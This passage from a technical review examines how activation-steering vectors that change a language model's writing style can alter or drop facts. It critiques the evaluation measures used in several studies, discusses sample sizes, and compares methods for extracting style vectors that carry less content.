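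In two of Shrivastava and colleagues' six models, severity quickly levelled off as the steering strength increased, and beyond that point it could no longer be used to tell strong steering from even stronger steering.

Coverage has problems too. Shrivastava and colleagues count the urgency and sentiment labels as values that the reply should contain. Adding a problem, an urgency and a sentiment to Alex's three values lowers the example reply's coverage from 1/3 to 1/6, and a good empathetic reply loses credit for not calling the customer "angry". If the check is a plain string search, it may also count accidental matches, such as the urgency label "high" in "highly" or the order number ORD-123 in ORD-1234. Their cases contain about 7.5 values on average but only six types, and their system puts back only one value per type, so even a flawless run would reach a coverage of only about 0.8.

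Neither measure checks what a reply says about the entities. Braun and colleagues print summaries of a news article about the airline Finnair. The unsteered summary says the airline admitted that it flew over Ukraine. Steered toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the same model wrote that the airline was quick to admit that it didn't fly over Ukraine, "which was a great relief for passengers". Both summaries mention Finnair and Ukraine, so both would pass a check for these names.

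### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts x and y is the cosine between their vectors e(x) and e(y):

similarity = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

Shen and colleagues average this over pairs of original and stylised answers and call the result semantic preservation.

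A crude model shows why this is a poor test for facts. Suppose that e(x) is the sum of one vector per token, where each vector has length 1 and the vectors of different tokens are perpendicular. If two texts each have n different tokens and share all but k of them, their similarity is (n − k)/n. Changing ORD-1234 to ORD-1243 might replace two tokens, "123" and "4", with "124" and "3". In a reply of 100 different tokens, this lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.98. An empathetic rewrite that keeps every fact but changes 40 tokens lowers it to 0.60. If every digit is its own token, swapping the 3 and the 4 changes only their order, so the similarity stays at exactly 1.

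Real embedding models take word order and context into account, so swapping two digits will lower the similarity somewhat. But the drop may be small, because the model fits the entire reply into one vector and two digits are a small part of it. Anyone planning to use such a model can test this in a few minutes by comparing the correct reply with a copy that has the digits swapped and with a faithful rewrite in another style. If the faithful rewrite scores lower than the copy with swapped digits, the measure is more sensitive to style than to facts.

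Braun and colleagues come closest to a published measurement. They scored 250 summaries at each steering strength with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words with those in a human-written reference summary, and also asked a language model to rate how faithful each summary was to its source. Between strengths 0 and 1, BERTScore fell from 0.60 to 0.54, while faithfulness fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. Between 1 and 1.5, BERTScore fell by another 0.03 and faithfulness by 0.08. BERTScore therefore fell twice as far in the range where faithfulness barely changed. Braun and colleagues conclude that the two measures agree. They do over the full range, because both collapse at the extremes, but they disagree at the mild strengths that people would want to use.

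Similarity is also a weak measure when the comparison text is the model's own unsteered answer, because a steered answer that repeats a falsehood from that text gets a high score. In Shen and colleagues' results for Shakespearean English, one method had an average similarity of 0.74, but their judge rated only 8 percent of its answers both true and informative.

### A model as judge

The judge in that comparison is a language model that answers two yes-or-no questions about each reply, whether it is true and whether it is informative. For reply i, T_i is 1 if the judge gives "yes" a higher score than "no" on truth, and 0 otherwise. I_i is the same for informativeness. The result is the share of the n replies that pass both tests:

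TI = (T_1·I_1 + … + T_n·I_n) / n

Informativeness matters because a reply that makes no factual claims can't be false. A steered model that answers every question with vague remarks about nature would score well if truth were the only measure.

A judge can recognise a reversed statement like the one about Finnair, which coverage and severity don't detect. But it needs the original text for comparison, since nothing about "ORD-1243" looks wrong without Alex's message. Even with the message, a single verdict on the whole reply doesn't show which fact changed, and the judge may overlook one wrong detail in a long, otherwise accurate answer. Heavy stylisation makes judging harder, and telling the judge to ignore style, as Shen and colleagues did, may not be enough.

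They also combine truth and style in a single score, which can hide what happened to the facts. They first multiply the classifier's style score, the embedding similarity and a fluency score to get an overall style score, OA. Then they take the harmonic mean of the two results:

S-TI = 2 · OA · TI / (OA + TI)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of OA and TI, the share of answers that are true and informative. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, and OA is below 0.22 for every method tested, partly because the fluency score is always low. If OA is 0.20 and TI doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, the combined score rises only from 0.27 to 0.32. Someone who has to keep the facts should therefore look at TI separately.

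### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a long text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and gives the share of them that a reference source supports:

precision = (supported claims) / (all claims in the reply)

Supplied facts are checked against the prompt, which is the reference source. The example reply makes three claims: the customer is Alex, the order number is ORD-1243, and the product is headphones. The prompt supports only the first and third, so precision is 2/3. The table compares the three measures on four replies to a message saying that the order is delayed.

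| Reply | Coverage | Severity | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Alex, order ORD-1243 for your headphones | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| We are so very sorry | 0 | 0 | no claims to check |
| Dear Alex, order ORD-1234 for your Wireless headphones will arrive on Thursday | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Dear Alex, we have cancelled order ORD-1234 for your Wireless headphones | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |

The last reply would alarm Alex the most, yet it has perfect coverage and perfect severity. Only the check of claims finds the error.

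Precision still doesn't penalise omissions, so a reply with one correct claim scores higher than a full reply with one mistake. Running the check in the other direction as well fixes this. For every fact on the list, the checker decides whether the reply states it correctly, contradicts it or leaves it out. This also separates substitutions from omissions, which coverage counts as the same failure. A language model can make most of these decisions, but comparing characters directly is safer for identifiers.

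Splitting a text into claims is harder when the style is figurative. One steered answer in Shen and colleagues' appendix says that old Apple computers "were constructed with a steed of steel". A checker has to decide whether this is a false claim about hardware or a figure of speech. Two checkers could reasonably disagree, and so report different error counts.

### Why a stable exam score is weak evidence

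Many steering studies report results on a standard exam such as MMLU to show that the model still works. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give good reason to distrust this evidence in *Steering at the Source*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser". A judge model rated the coherence of the replies from 0 to 100. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5 percent for every persona except hallucinating, even at steering strengths that made the replies incoherent.

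In one example, the humorous Qwen model was asked how to recycle household items. Without steering, it gave a jokey but usable answer with a coherence score of 78. Coherence fell to 11 at α = 1.5 and to 2 at α = 2, where much of the answer consisted of the word "like".

The format of the exam probably explains much of this. An MMLU question offers four options, and the model only has to give the right letter the highest score. There is no obvious reason for a humour vector to raise B more than C, so it can change all four scores without changing their order. A written reply runs to hundreds of tokens, and each wrong token becomes part of the text the model continues from. The exam also doesn't test whether the model can copy an order number correctly.

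A fall in MMLU is still informative, although the absence of one proves little. MMLU did fall at high strengths in the angle-norm experiments described earlier, which used different vectors and applied them differently.

Two other common measures did only slightly better. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the unsteered model, didn't track the collapse in coherence in Qwen and tracked it only roughly in Llama. One likely reason is that endless repetition is easy to predict. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at smaller steering strengths.

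A coherence score can't replace a factual check either. Izawa and colleagues told their judge that a coherent answer that is "completely incorrect could still score 100". But the same instructions reserve a score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, so it isn't clear what score a fluent but false answer should get.

### How many cases, and who reads them

The main result should be one number per version, such as the share of cases in which the reply contradicts or omits a required fact or adds an unsupported claim. Suppose that the true share is 2 percent without steering and 5 percent with it. The number of cases needed in each version is approximately

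n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power of the test). With 0.05 and 0.02, the formula gives about 585 cases. Distinguishing 5 percent from 4 percent would take about 6,700.

With 250 cases in each version, the chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 2 percent is only about 45 percent, and with 100 it is about 21 percent. Even if 100 replies contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

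Sample sizes in this field are often small. Every truth score in Shen and colleagues' main table is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests that they tested 72 questions. With 72 questions, a truth score of one third has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, but all four versions answer the same cases, and some cases are hard for any version, perhaps because the message contains two order numbers. A paired comparison can therefore need fewer cases. It counts only those where exactly one of the two replies is wrong. If every case that goes wrong without steering also goes wrong with it, the test needs about 260 cases instead of 585. If half of them do, it needs about 430. If errors in the two versions are independent, pairing does not reduce the number of cases needed.

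Pairing helps only if the analysis uses it. Shrivastava and colleagues generated replies with and without masking for the same 100 cases, but compared them with Welch's t-test, which treats the two groups as independent.

The sample size is the number of cases. Ten facts from one message aren't ten independent observations, because a reply that breaks down is likely to lose several of them at once. Choosing one steering strength and one measure in advance for the main comparison also helps, because ten independent comparisons at the 5 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

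All of these calculations assume that the checker is right, and someone has to read a sample of replies to confirm that. Suppose software flags 25 of 585 steered replies, all correctly, and passes the other 560. Someone reads 100 of the passed replies and finds errors in 3. About 17 of the 560 are then probably wrong, which makes the error rate about 7 percent rather than the 4 percent flagged by the software. The sample has to include replies from every version, because software may miss more errors in heavily stylised text, which would distort the comparison between steered and unsteered replies.

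Reading the answers can reveal factual errors. In their appendix, Shen and colleagues present a set of answers from their own method as both stylish and accurate, but one of them says that scholars in the Middle Ages generally believed the Earth was flat. This is a popular misconception of the kind that TruthfulQA tests.

Readers need difficult cases as well as obvious ones. Izawa and colleagues found that people agreed with their judge model on coherence in 92 percent of comparisons, but each comparison paired a text scoring above 80 with one scoring between 10 and 30. Agreement on such pairs doesn't show whether the judge is reliable when a fluent reply has one wrong digit. Readers also shouldn't know which replies come from the steered model. Mixing in the prompted replies hides this because they have the same style.

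## How much factual damage style steering has been found to do

The clearest measurement of factual damage comes from a test in Chinese. Without steering, a judge rated 68 percent of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to general-knowledge questions both true and informative. Four steering methods that made the model write in the style of an eighteenth-century novel reduced that share to between 10 and 31 percent. Other experiments with style vectors have measured tone, comprehensibility and summary quality, and factual errors appear mostly as examples.

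### General-knowledge questions in a literary style

The Chinese result comes from the benchmark Shen and colleagues used to test their own remedy. They steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat toward two styles, Shakespearean English and the Chinese of *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They computed the vectors for each style from about 4,000 questions, each with a styled and an ordinary answer. The steered model then answered questions from TruthfulQA, in English for the Shakespearean style and in a Chinese translation by ChatGPT-4o for the novel's style, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

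They ran five earlier methods for comparison. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is close to the basic recipe. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the output of selected attention heads. DRESS steers along several style directions and adapts the strength during generation. Vector prompt turns an instruction into a steering vector. LM-Steer transforms the output embeddings, the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, and leaves the inner layers unchanged.

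| Method | Shakespeare: recognised as the style | Shakespeare: true and informative | *Red Chamber*: recognised as the style | *Red Chamber*: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 0.388 | 0.236 | 0.075 | 0.597 |
| Vector prompt | 0.988 | 0.083 | 0.988 | 0.222 |
| CAA | 0.813 | 0.139 | 0.963 | 0.292 |
| ITI | 0.988 | 0.194 | 0.975 | 0.097 |
| DRESS | 0.975 | 0.333 | 0.988 | 0.306 |

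Even DRESS, the best of the five in English, gave an acceptable answer to only one question in three. LM-Steer has the highest truth score in Chinese, but a classifier recognised the novel's style in only 7.5 percent of its answers, so it mostly left the style unchanged. The English test had about 72 questions, so the four-answer gap between CAA and ITI could easily be chance. DRESS leads CAA by 14 answers, or 19 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 33.

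The style shares are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that Shen and colleagues scored style on 80 answers and truth on 72. If so, the two scores in each row are not based on exactly the same answers.

#### The missing baseline

Low scores alone don't show damage, because TruthfulQA is hard and the unsteered model would also get questions wrong. The main table in the preprint by Shen and colleagues has no row for the unsteered model, and the conference version has none either.

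The conference version does contain a substitute for the Chinese test. Shen and colleagues' method adds at most K style vectors and K truth vectors to each selected head, and they tried several values of K, including 0. When K is 0, their formula adds nothing to the activations, so the model should behave as if unsteered. They don't call this row a baseline, but its scores look like baseline scores. The combined style score is 0.004, close to zero, and 49 of the 72 answers (0.681) are true and informative.

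CAA produced 21 acceptable answers, down from 49. The fall is 39 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of about 24 to 54, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. DRESS produced 22, vector prompt 16 and ITI 7. LM-Steer produced 43, and a difference of six answers is well within chance. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues applied only the style part of their method, and about a third of the answers were true and informative. Their vectors therefore did roughly as much damage as CAA's when nothing counteracted them.

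The table has no baseline for Shakespearean English, and the Chinese baseline can't substitute for one because the judge, GPT-4o, followed different instructions in the two languages. In English it had to decide whether an answer was correct and whether it was helpful, while in Chinese the answer only had to be correct *to some degree* and helpful to some degree in any respect. The Chinese standard is easier to meet, which probably explains part of the difference between the two halves of the table. An English baseline could be well below the Chinese figure of 0.68, in which case steering did less damage in English than a comparison with that figure suggests.

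Another weakness is that the judge's instructions include the question and the answer but none of the verified answers that come with TruthfulQA, so GPT-4o had to rely on what it had learned in training. That may be good enough for famous misconceptions, but it gives less assurance when an answer mixes a correct conclusion with invented details in archaic spelling.

#### What the wrong answers look like

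Shen and colleagues print answers to five questions in each language. They chose these to show their method at its best, so the examples can't establish error rates, but they show what sort of failure the scores include.

In one example, the model was asked which country has the most Nobel laureates. Under both ITI and DRESS, it named Sweden instead of the correct answer, the United States. An archaic style gives no reason to name Sweden. One possible cause is that steering weakens the model's recall, so it falls back on the association between the prize and the country that awards most of it.

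The model makes the same flat-Earth mistake under DRESS as under Shen and colleagues' own method, although its DRESS answer is in modern rather than Shakespearean English. Since two different interventions produced the same popular misconception, the unsteered model may well repeat it too, in which case steering caused neither error.

The Chinese examples are stranger. When asked whether Apple computers can get viruses, the model steered with ITI produced a phrase that means roughly "Who cares!" When asked what the Emancipation Proclamation did, it described a couple who look at each other and say "good" three times. With DRESS, the model's answer to the same question was that it would be hard to explain in a few words.

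These three replies omit the answer and sound like dialogue from a novel, but they make no false claims about computers or American history. Similarly, the judge rated 29 of the vector prompt's 72 Chinese answers correct to some degree but only 16 helpful, all of them among the 29, so 13 answers contained something correct without being helpful. Shen and colleagues' term "truthfulness collapse" is therefore a little misleading for the Chinese test, where part of the loss comes from the model no longer answering. A user who needed the answer is no better off, but the remedy might be different. An instruction to answer the question before adding any flourish could recover some omissions, but it would do little to correct the Sweden answer.

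#### Three more models

The conference version repeats the comparison on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The English results are similar. Across the four models and five earlier methods, the share of true and informative answers ranges from 0.04 to 0.33 and averages 0.16.

The Chinese results are more useful because they vary more. The scores for CAA on Qwen2-7B-Instruct match those on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat to four decimal places in all eight columns, which is almost certainly a copying error, so one row has to be discarded. In five of the remaining 19 results, the classifier recognised the target style in fewer than half of the answers, and the share of true and informative answers averaged 0.56. In the other 14, it recognised the style in at least three quarters of the answers, and the average share was 0.29.

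LM-Steer produced the fewest acceptable answers on the model where it changed the style most. On the three Qwen models, it produced the novel's style in 8 to 41 percent of answers, and 60 to 72 percent of its answers were acceptable. On Llama, it produced the style in 89 percent of answers, and only 4 percent were acceptable. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, these results make it hard to credit any of these methods with protecting the facts unless it also changed the style.

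Shen and colleagues vary the steering strength for their own method but score each earlier method at a single strength, which they don't report. They chose those settings while proposing a competing method, and the gap affects every row of the comparison. CAA at half the strength might have kept many more answers and still sounded Shakespearean. They also describe ITI inconsistently, once as a method that locates the relevant attention heads and once as one that trains with a preference objective, so it isn't clear which they ran.

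### Factual prompts scored for tone

An older result seems to contradict these findings. Konen and colleagues gave Alpaca-7B fifty questions with clear answers, such as how many bones the human body has and in which year the Berlin Wall fell. They concluded that steering could influence the output only marginally on such questions. They welcomed this because a style vector shouldn't stop a model from giving a neutral answer to a factual question.

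They measured the tone of the steered answers with a sentiment analyser and an emotion classifier, found no notable differences, and left the sentiment plots out of the paper. These tools can't detect a wrong answer. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall fell in 1979" are equally neutral and would get the same sentiment score. The result is good evidence that short factual answers stay neutral in tone under steering, but it doesn't show how many of the fifty answers were right.

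Their appendix also qualifies the conclusion that facts resist steering. In an evaluation that included the factual questions, steering with emotion vectors from the slower, optimiser-based method at strengths of 0.75 and above produced mainly repeated emotion words, which do not answer the questions. The vectors made from recorded activations were much more stable on factual questions, so the conclusion holds at most for that kind of vector and at the strengths they tried.

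In one example from Konen and colleagues, details supplied in the prompt disappear as steering gets stronger. The prompt asks for a review of headphones that the user bought online last week. The unsteered reply keeps "online" but changes "last week" to "recently". At a strength of 0.6, the reply still mentions when and where the headphones were bought. At 1.2, it praises the headphones "you got" and mentions neither. At 1.9, it repeats the word "great". Konen and colleagues present the example as steering toward negative sentiment, but the replies become more enthusiastic as the strength rises, so either the label or the sign of the vector must be wrong. Although this is only one prompt, it fits the expectation that stronger steering first removes details and only later makes the sentence incoherent.

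### What human readers rated

The human evaluation of style vectors has a better sample but doesn't fill the gap. Diallo and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model toward six emotions and had it answer 19 prompts. Ten people rated the texts for each prompt, including their comprehensibility on a scale from 0 to 7.

For anger, disgust and fear, the average comprehensibility rating fell slightly, from between 5.8 and 5.9 without steering to about 5.7 at a strength of 0.15. At 0.35, the strongest setting, it was 4.1 for anger and fear and 2.8 for disgust. Diallo and colleagues therefore recommend strengths around 0.15, which already make most of the emotions noticeable.

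This recommendation is about readability, and the example texts show how much content can change while a text remains readable. The prompt was to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. In the unsteered text, the family has bacon and toast for breakfast, buys fresh produce, and watches television together after a dinner of spaghetti and meatballs. In the text steered toward anger at 0.2, the family is too poor to buy the children new clothes or own a washing machine. Texts with that setting had an average comprehensibility of 5.6, only 0.3 below the unsteered average. In the text steered toward sadness at 0.35, the father, who works in an office in the unsteered version, works long hours in a factory for little pay.

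Since the prompt doesn't describe a particular family, most of these differences aren't factual errors. But household statistics could confirm or refute the claim that a *typical* family couldn't afford a washing machine, and the vector introduced that claim while the text stayed clear. If the prompt had contained notes on a real household, the same shift would have changed the father's job and the family's income.

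The other prompts offer few chances to look for errors. They include requests for a fairy tale, song lyrics, a letter to one's parents and an opinion on government. The closest to a factual test is a request for a plot summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, which a rater could have checked against the book.

### Summaries, where the prompt supplies the facts

Braun and colleagues studied summarization, which is closer to the problem of Alex's order because a summary has to carry over facts from an article in the prompt. The summaries were one sentence long for a chat, three for a news story and ten for a scientific paper. The vectors came from 100 pairs of texts per property, written to differ mainly in that property.

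They describe two stages of damage, mostly at steering strengths above 2 in either direction. First, the model invents facts that suit the target, such as good news in a summary steered toward positive sentiment. At still higher strengths, the text breaks down into repeated words associated with the vector. Someone choosing a strength by eye could miss the invented facts, because they appear while the text is still fluent.

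Braun and colleagues report that models invented facts much more often when steered for sentiment than for readability. This is one of the few findings that separate a fairly pure style from a property tied to content. It is encouraging for people who want to steer formality or simplicity, and it fits the idea that a steering vector harms facts most when it carries content of its own. Braun and colleagues also report that larger models stayed faithful and coherent at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Both findings are observations from reading the output, without a count of invented facts per property or per model, so neither shows how much safer it would be to steer readability or use a larger model.

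Most of their numerical evidence measures general quality. They compared the summaries with human-written references by shared wording and BERTScore, and measured perplexity and repetition. On Llama 8B, the scores against the references stayed stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Yet the summary with the false denial by Finnair came from steering at 1.5, at the edge of the range that looks safe on average. Their closest measure of factual accuracy is a separate faithfulness rating by a language model, which barely fell at strengths up to 1.

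They also checked whether steering one property changed another, and found little effect except that toxicity vectors made summaries more negative. These checks could miss factual errors, because they covered only topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and a wrong date or name need not change any of these.

### Whether the steering or the style is to blame

The most direct comparison for style steering is asking for the style in the prompt. Konen and colleagues did this by adding a request to answer in a positive or an angry manner, but they scored only the tone of the answers. Shen and colleagues did not test a prompt without steering. Their "vector prompt" method turns the instruction into a steering vector and still intervenes in the model, so its very low truth scores are not evidence that asking for Shakespearean style in the prompt would do the same harm.

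Braun and colleagues compared steering with prompting and found that prompting had a negligible effect on the quality of summaries. This doesn't by itself show that steering is to blame, because the two methods can change style by different amounts. Their results for the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, allow a comparison at a similar strength of style. On news articles, the average sentiment of its summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1. An instruction to be optimistic raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2.

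Steering at strength 1 thus changed the style slightly less than the instruction did, and in Braun and colleagues' tests serious damage began at higher strengths. If this model also loses only a little faithfulness between strengths 0 and 1, then neither method does much harm at equal sentiment. Steering at strength 2 can't be compared with the instruction, because the instruction never produced summaries that positive.

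A summary may not be able to reach a sentiment of 0.79 and stay faithful to its source. If an article reports a factory closure that cost 300 jobs, a mildly positive summary can focus on the retraining scheme mentioned in the article's final paragraph. A glowing summary has to leave out the closure or invent a benefit, whether it comes from a person, a prompt or a steering vector. Some of the inventions at high steering strengths could therefore come from the target sentiment rather than from the steering method. Testing this would require summaries that reach 0.79 through prompting or human writing, and a count of the invented facts in those and in the steered summaries.

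Simplicity makes it easier to tell whether the style or the steering method causes the damage, since almost any article can be put simply without changing what happened. On the same model, an instruction to use simple language lowered the average complexity score from 6.00 to 5.00, and steering at strength 1 lowered it to 4.94. At strength 2 the average rose to 5.40, and the standard deviation doubled from 2.8 to 5.7. Writing simply doesn't require either change, so the method is the likelier cause here.

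Combining steering with a matching instruction also suggests that the damage depends on steering strength rather than on how much the style changes. With Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by roughly 0.5, while the combination needed a strength of only 0.5 for the same shift. The combination should therefore preserve more facts if the damage depends on strength, but not if it depends on the change in style. Braun and colleagues report that the combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths. This favours the strength explanation, but the result concerns quality in general rather than facts.

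The literary test is harder to interpret. The Chinese replies that dodge the question sound like competent imitations of a novel's characters, and a model prompted to talk like them might dodge it too. Naming Sweden looks more like impaired recall. Fine-tuning would be another useful comparison, because a model trained on the same 4,000 styled answers would produce the style without a vector added during generation. If that model also named Sweden, the error would come from the styled answers or the style they teach. Shen and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of intervening during generation, so we can't tell from their benchmark which errors steering causes.

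### Why there is no general rate of leakage

Measured losses range from one percentage point, for the faithfulness of summaries at strength 1, to 58 points, for ITI on the Chinese test. These figures measure different things, so their average would not be meaningful. The first is based on an average rating of how well summaries match an article in the prompt, and the second on a share of questions that the model had to answer from memory in the voice of a classic novel.

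TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, so large losses are more likely on it than on everyday questions. A small disturbance may be enough to move the model from the right answer to a tempting wrong one, which is less likely when the question is how many chambers the heart has. Literary styles are also extreme. A formal or sympathetic reply to a customer is much closer to how these models already write, and should need weaker steering.

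The narrower conclusion is fairly secure. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, every earlier method that made a literary style unmistakable left fewer than half of the answers both true and informative. For the one model and language with a usable baseline, most of that loss is too large to be due to chance. The conclusion covers only the steering strengths Shen and colleagues used, vectors made from their styled answers, and GPT-4o's judgement.

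These experiments give no error rate for copying names and identifiers. Braun and colleagues' articles contain many names and dates, but nobody counted how many survived in the summaries. Shrivastava and colleagues did count supplied values in customer-support replies, but their experiment was designed to test placeholders. A company can't use a Shakespearean model's errors about Nobel laureates to estimate how often a sympathetic vector would lose an order number.

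## Extracting a style vector that carries less content

A company that wants fewer changed facts can start with how it extracts the style vector. In the earlier notation, the aim is to keep the style, s, while shrinking the content that varies from pair to pair, c_i, and the content difference that all the pairs share, b. The available methods differ mainly in what they subtract from the styled text. None of the studies that tried them on writing style counted names or numbers, and only one had a judge rate the steered answers for accuracy.

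### Two versions of the same text

The simplest method is to write every text twice, once in the style and once plainly, and then follow the basic recipe. The recipe averages each collection separately, so shuffling the pairs would give the same vector. Pairing helps only by making the two collections cover the same facts. If the styled and plain versions differ in content in the same way across many pairs, that difference still ends up in the vector.

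Suppose that all 100 plain replies give the order number and 30 of the 100 empathetic ones leave it out. Let d be the average activation of texts with an order number minus that of texts without one. The vector then contains −0.3d, and steering at α = 3 adds −0.9d, so the company's empathy vector would also push the model to leave out order numbers. A string search can prevent this by discarding any pair in which one version lacks a listed value. Shrivastava and colleagues go further and write their contrast texts with placeholders.

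Writing the pairs takes the most effort, although a language model can do much of it. For their formality vector, Wang and colleagues took 16,000 sentence pairs from a public collection and had GPT-4.1 turn each into a question with a formal and an informal answer. Their instructions let GPT-4.1 add material as long as the two answers stayed "semantically consistent", which is looser than requiring the same facts.

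Matched pairs don't guarantee a good vector. When Wang and colleagues steered toward formal text, a plain difference of averages scored 6.83 out of 10 for formality and 6.25 for fluency, while their method, Causal-Steer, scored 8.61 and 8.66. Their judge rated only relevance, fluency, tone and formality, so no measurement supports their claim of the highest "scientific accuracy" on this test.

### A neutral answer to the same prompt

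People rarely write the same message twice, so an author's past texts usually have no plain counterpart. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, have a model supply one. Their method, StyleVector, has four steps:

1. Collect prompts x_i that the author has answered, with the author's answers y_i.
2. Have a general model (GPT-3.5-turbo in the main experiments) answer the same prompts. Its answers ŷ_i serve as the neutral texts.
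3. Run each prompt with each answer through the model that will be steered, and record the last token's activation at one layer.
4. Average the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(x_i, y_i) − h(x_i, ŷ_i)]

Content determined by the prompt should appear in both answers and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If a support agent handles only headphone orders, both answers mention headphones. But facts that aren't in the prompt, such as the date of a refund, appear only in the agent's answer and stay in the difference. Averaging over many texts shrinks the contribution of one-off facts. With the earlier example's numbers, the cosine with pure style is 0.89 for 34 past texts (the average history in Zhang and colleagues' review task) and 0.98 for 287 (the average in their headline task). Recurring content remains after averaging, so if the agent always offers a 10 percent voucher and the neutral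 model never does, the vector contains the voucher, and a steered reply may offer Alex one that doesn't exist.

The difference between human and machine writing also stays in the vector. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate users' texts from neutral ones at every layer, and took this as evidence that the activations encode each user's style. But the users' texts were all written by people and the neutral ones were all generated by a model, so the classifier may have learned to tell human from machine writing instead. Replacing the neutral texts with other people's answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

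Zhang and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat on six tasks, including headlines, product reviews and titles for scientific papers. They scored the output by its word overlap with what the author had really written. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and relates its length to the lengths of both texts:

ROUGE-L = 2 · (shared words) / (words in the output + words in the reference)

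Scores rose over the unsteered model by between 0.2 percent for abstracts and 25.8 percent for paper titles. This is evidence that the text matches the author more closely, but not that it is accurate. For the reference "Order ORD-1234 arrives on 4 March", the correct paraphrase "Order ORD-1234 will arrive on 4 March" scores 0.77, while "Order ORD-1243 arrives on 4 March", which has the wrong order number, scores 0.83. Invented facts can also raise the score, because an author's real text often contains facts that aren't in the prompt, and a lucky guess at them adds overlap.

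One of Zhang and colleagues' examples contains an invented number. The prompt is to write a headline for an article that offers "a few tips" on keeping teenagers safe online. They had GPT rewrite the author's past headlines without colons, recomputed the vector and got "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". They present this as a change of style that keeps the meaning, but the prompt doesn't specify five tips. They also describe a group of authors who like to open headlines with a number and close them with "(PHOTOS)" or "(VIDEO)". Even a vector that captured this habit perfectly would push the model to add a number and one of these labels, whether or not they match the article.

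A single vector gives no way to turn off only the counting habit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their vector may merge an author's word choice, sentence structure and way of organising a text, and that people write differently in formal emails and casual posts. They also say that simple subtraction may not fully separate style from content.

### Keeping only the words that an author's history predicts

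An author's past text contains plenty of words that anyone would have written. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove them before making the vector. For each token t in a past text, they ask a model how likely the token is with and without the author's other texts, H⁻, in view:

Δ_t = log p(t | H⁻, context) − log p(t | context)

They keep tokens whose Δ_t is at least 1.0 for reviews and 0.7 for Reddit posts. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 1.0 means the other texts make the token at least 2.7 times as likely.

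This should filter out one-off facts. The agent's other messages don't make an old order number easier to predict, so its digits have a Δ near zero. The voucher still passes the filter easily, because if the agent's history raises the probability of "voucher" from 1 to 20 percent, Δ is about 3. The method therefore reduces c_i but not b. This suits Zhao and colleagues, who are looking for an author's preferences and not just style.

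The selected tokens don't form sentences, so another model turns them into a description p_i that sums up their content and style. The final vector mixes this description with the original text:

v = (1/n) Σ [γ·h(y_i) + (1 − γ)·h(p_i) − h(ŷ_i)]

The weight γ was 0.4 for reviews and 0.1 for posts. Mixing in the description may undo some of the cancellation. If the author's text and the neutral answer share the topic k_i but the description omits it, the formula leaves γk_i − k_i, which is −0.6k_i for reviews, so the vector steers the reply away from the topic. These leftovers would average out over many unrelated past texts, but in the experiments each vector seems to be computed from only the two past texts most similar to the new request, whose topics are likely to resemble the one the reply has to cover.

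Zhao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on two tasks, film and television reviews and Reddit posts, using the 100 most active users in each. They compared the models' outputs with the users' real texts by word overlap and embedding similarity. SteerX did better than StyleVector in 12 of 16 comparisons and worse in four. Their primary measure was METEOR, which also counts word stems and synonyms as matches. On it, the differences ranged from −0.0008 to +0.0044 on scores of about 0.2. They report no margins of error, so chance could explain differences this small. The gains were larger when they applied the same idea to a method that changes the token scores at the output, but that method doesn't use a style vector.

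They didn't check the facts in the steered text. According to their example description, a user's reviews often include "quantifiable observations, such as star ratings". The prompt in that example gives a five-star rating, so the steered review can mention it truthfully. If a prompt contains no figures, steering toward quantifiable observations may lead the model to make some up.

### The same text through two models

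Causal-Steer, Wang and colleagues' method, needs two collections of text in contrasting styles, but the collections don't have to match in content. Wang and colleagues train an adapter on each, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ frozen and learns a small change ΔW. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the change is the product of two thin matrices. At the rank they used, 8, these hold 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. During training, an additional loss term pulls texts of the same style together in activation space and pushes texts of different styles apart. They then run each text d through the model with and without the adapter and subtract:

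Δv(d) = h(W₀ + ΔW, d) − h(W₀, d)

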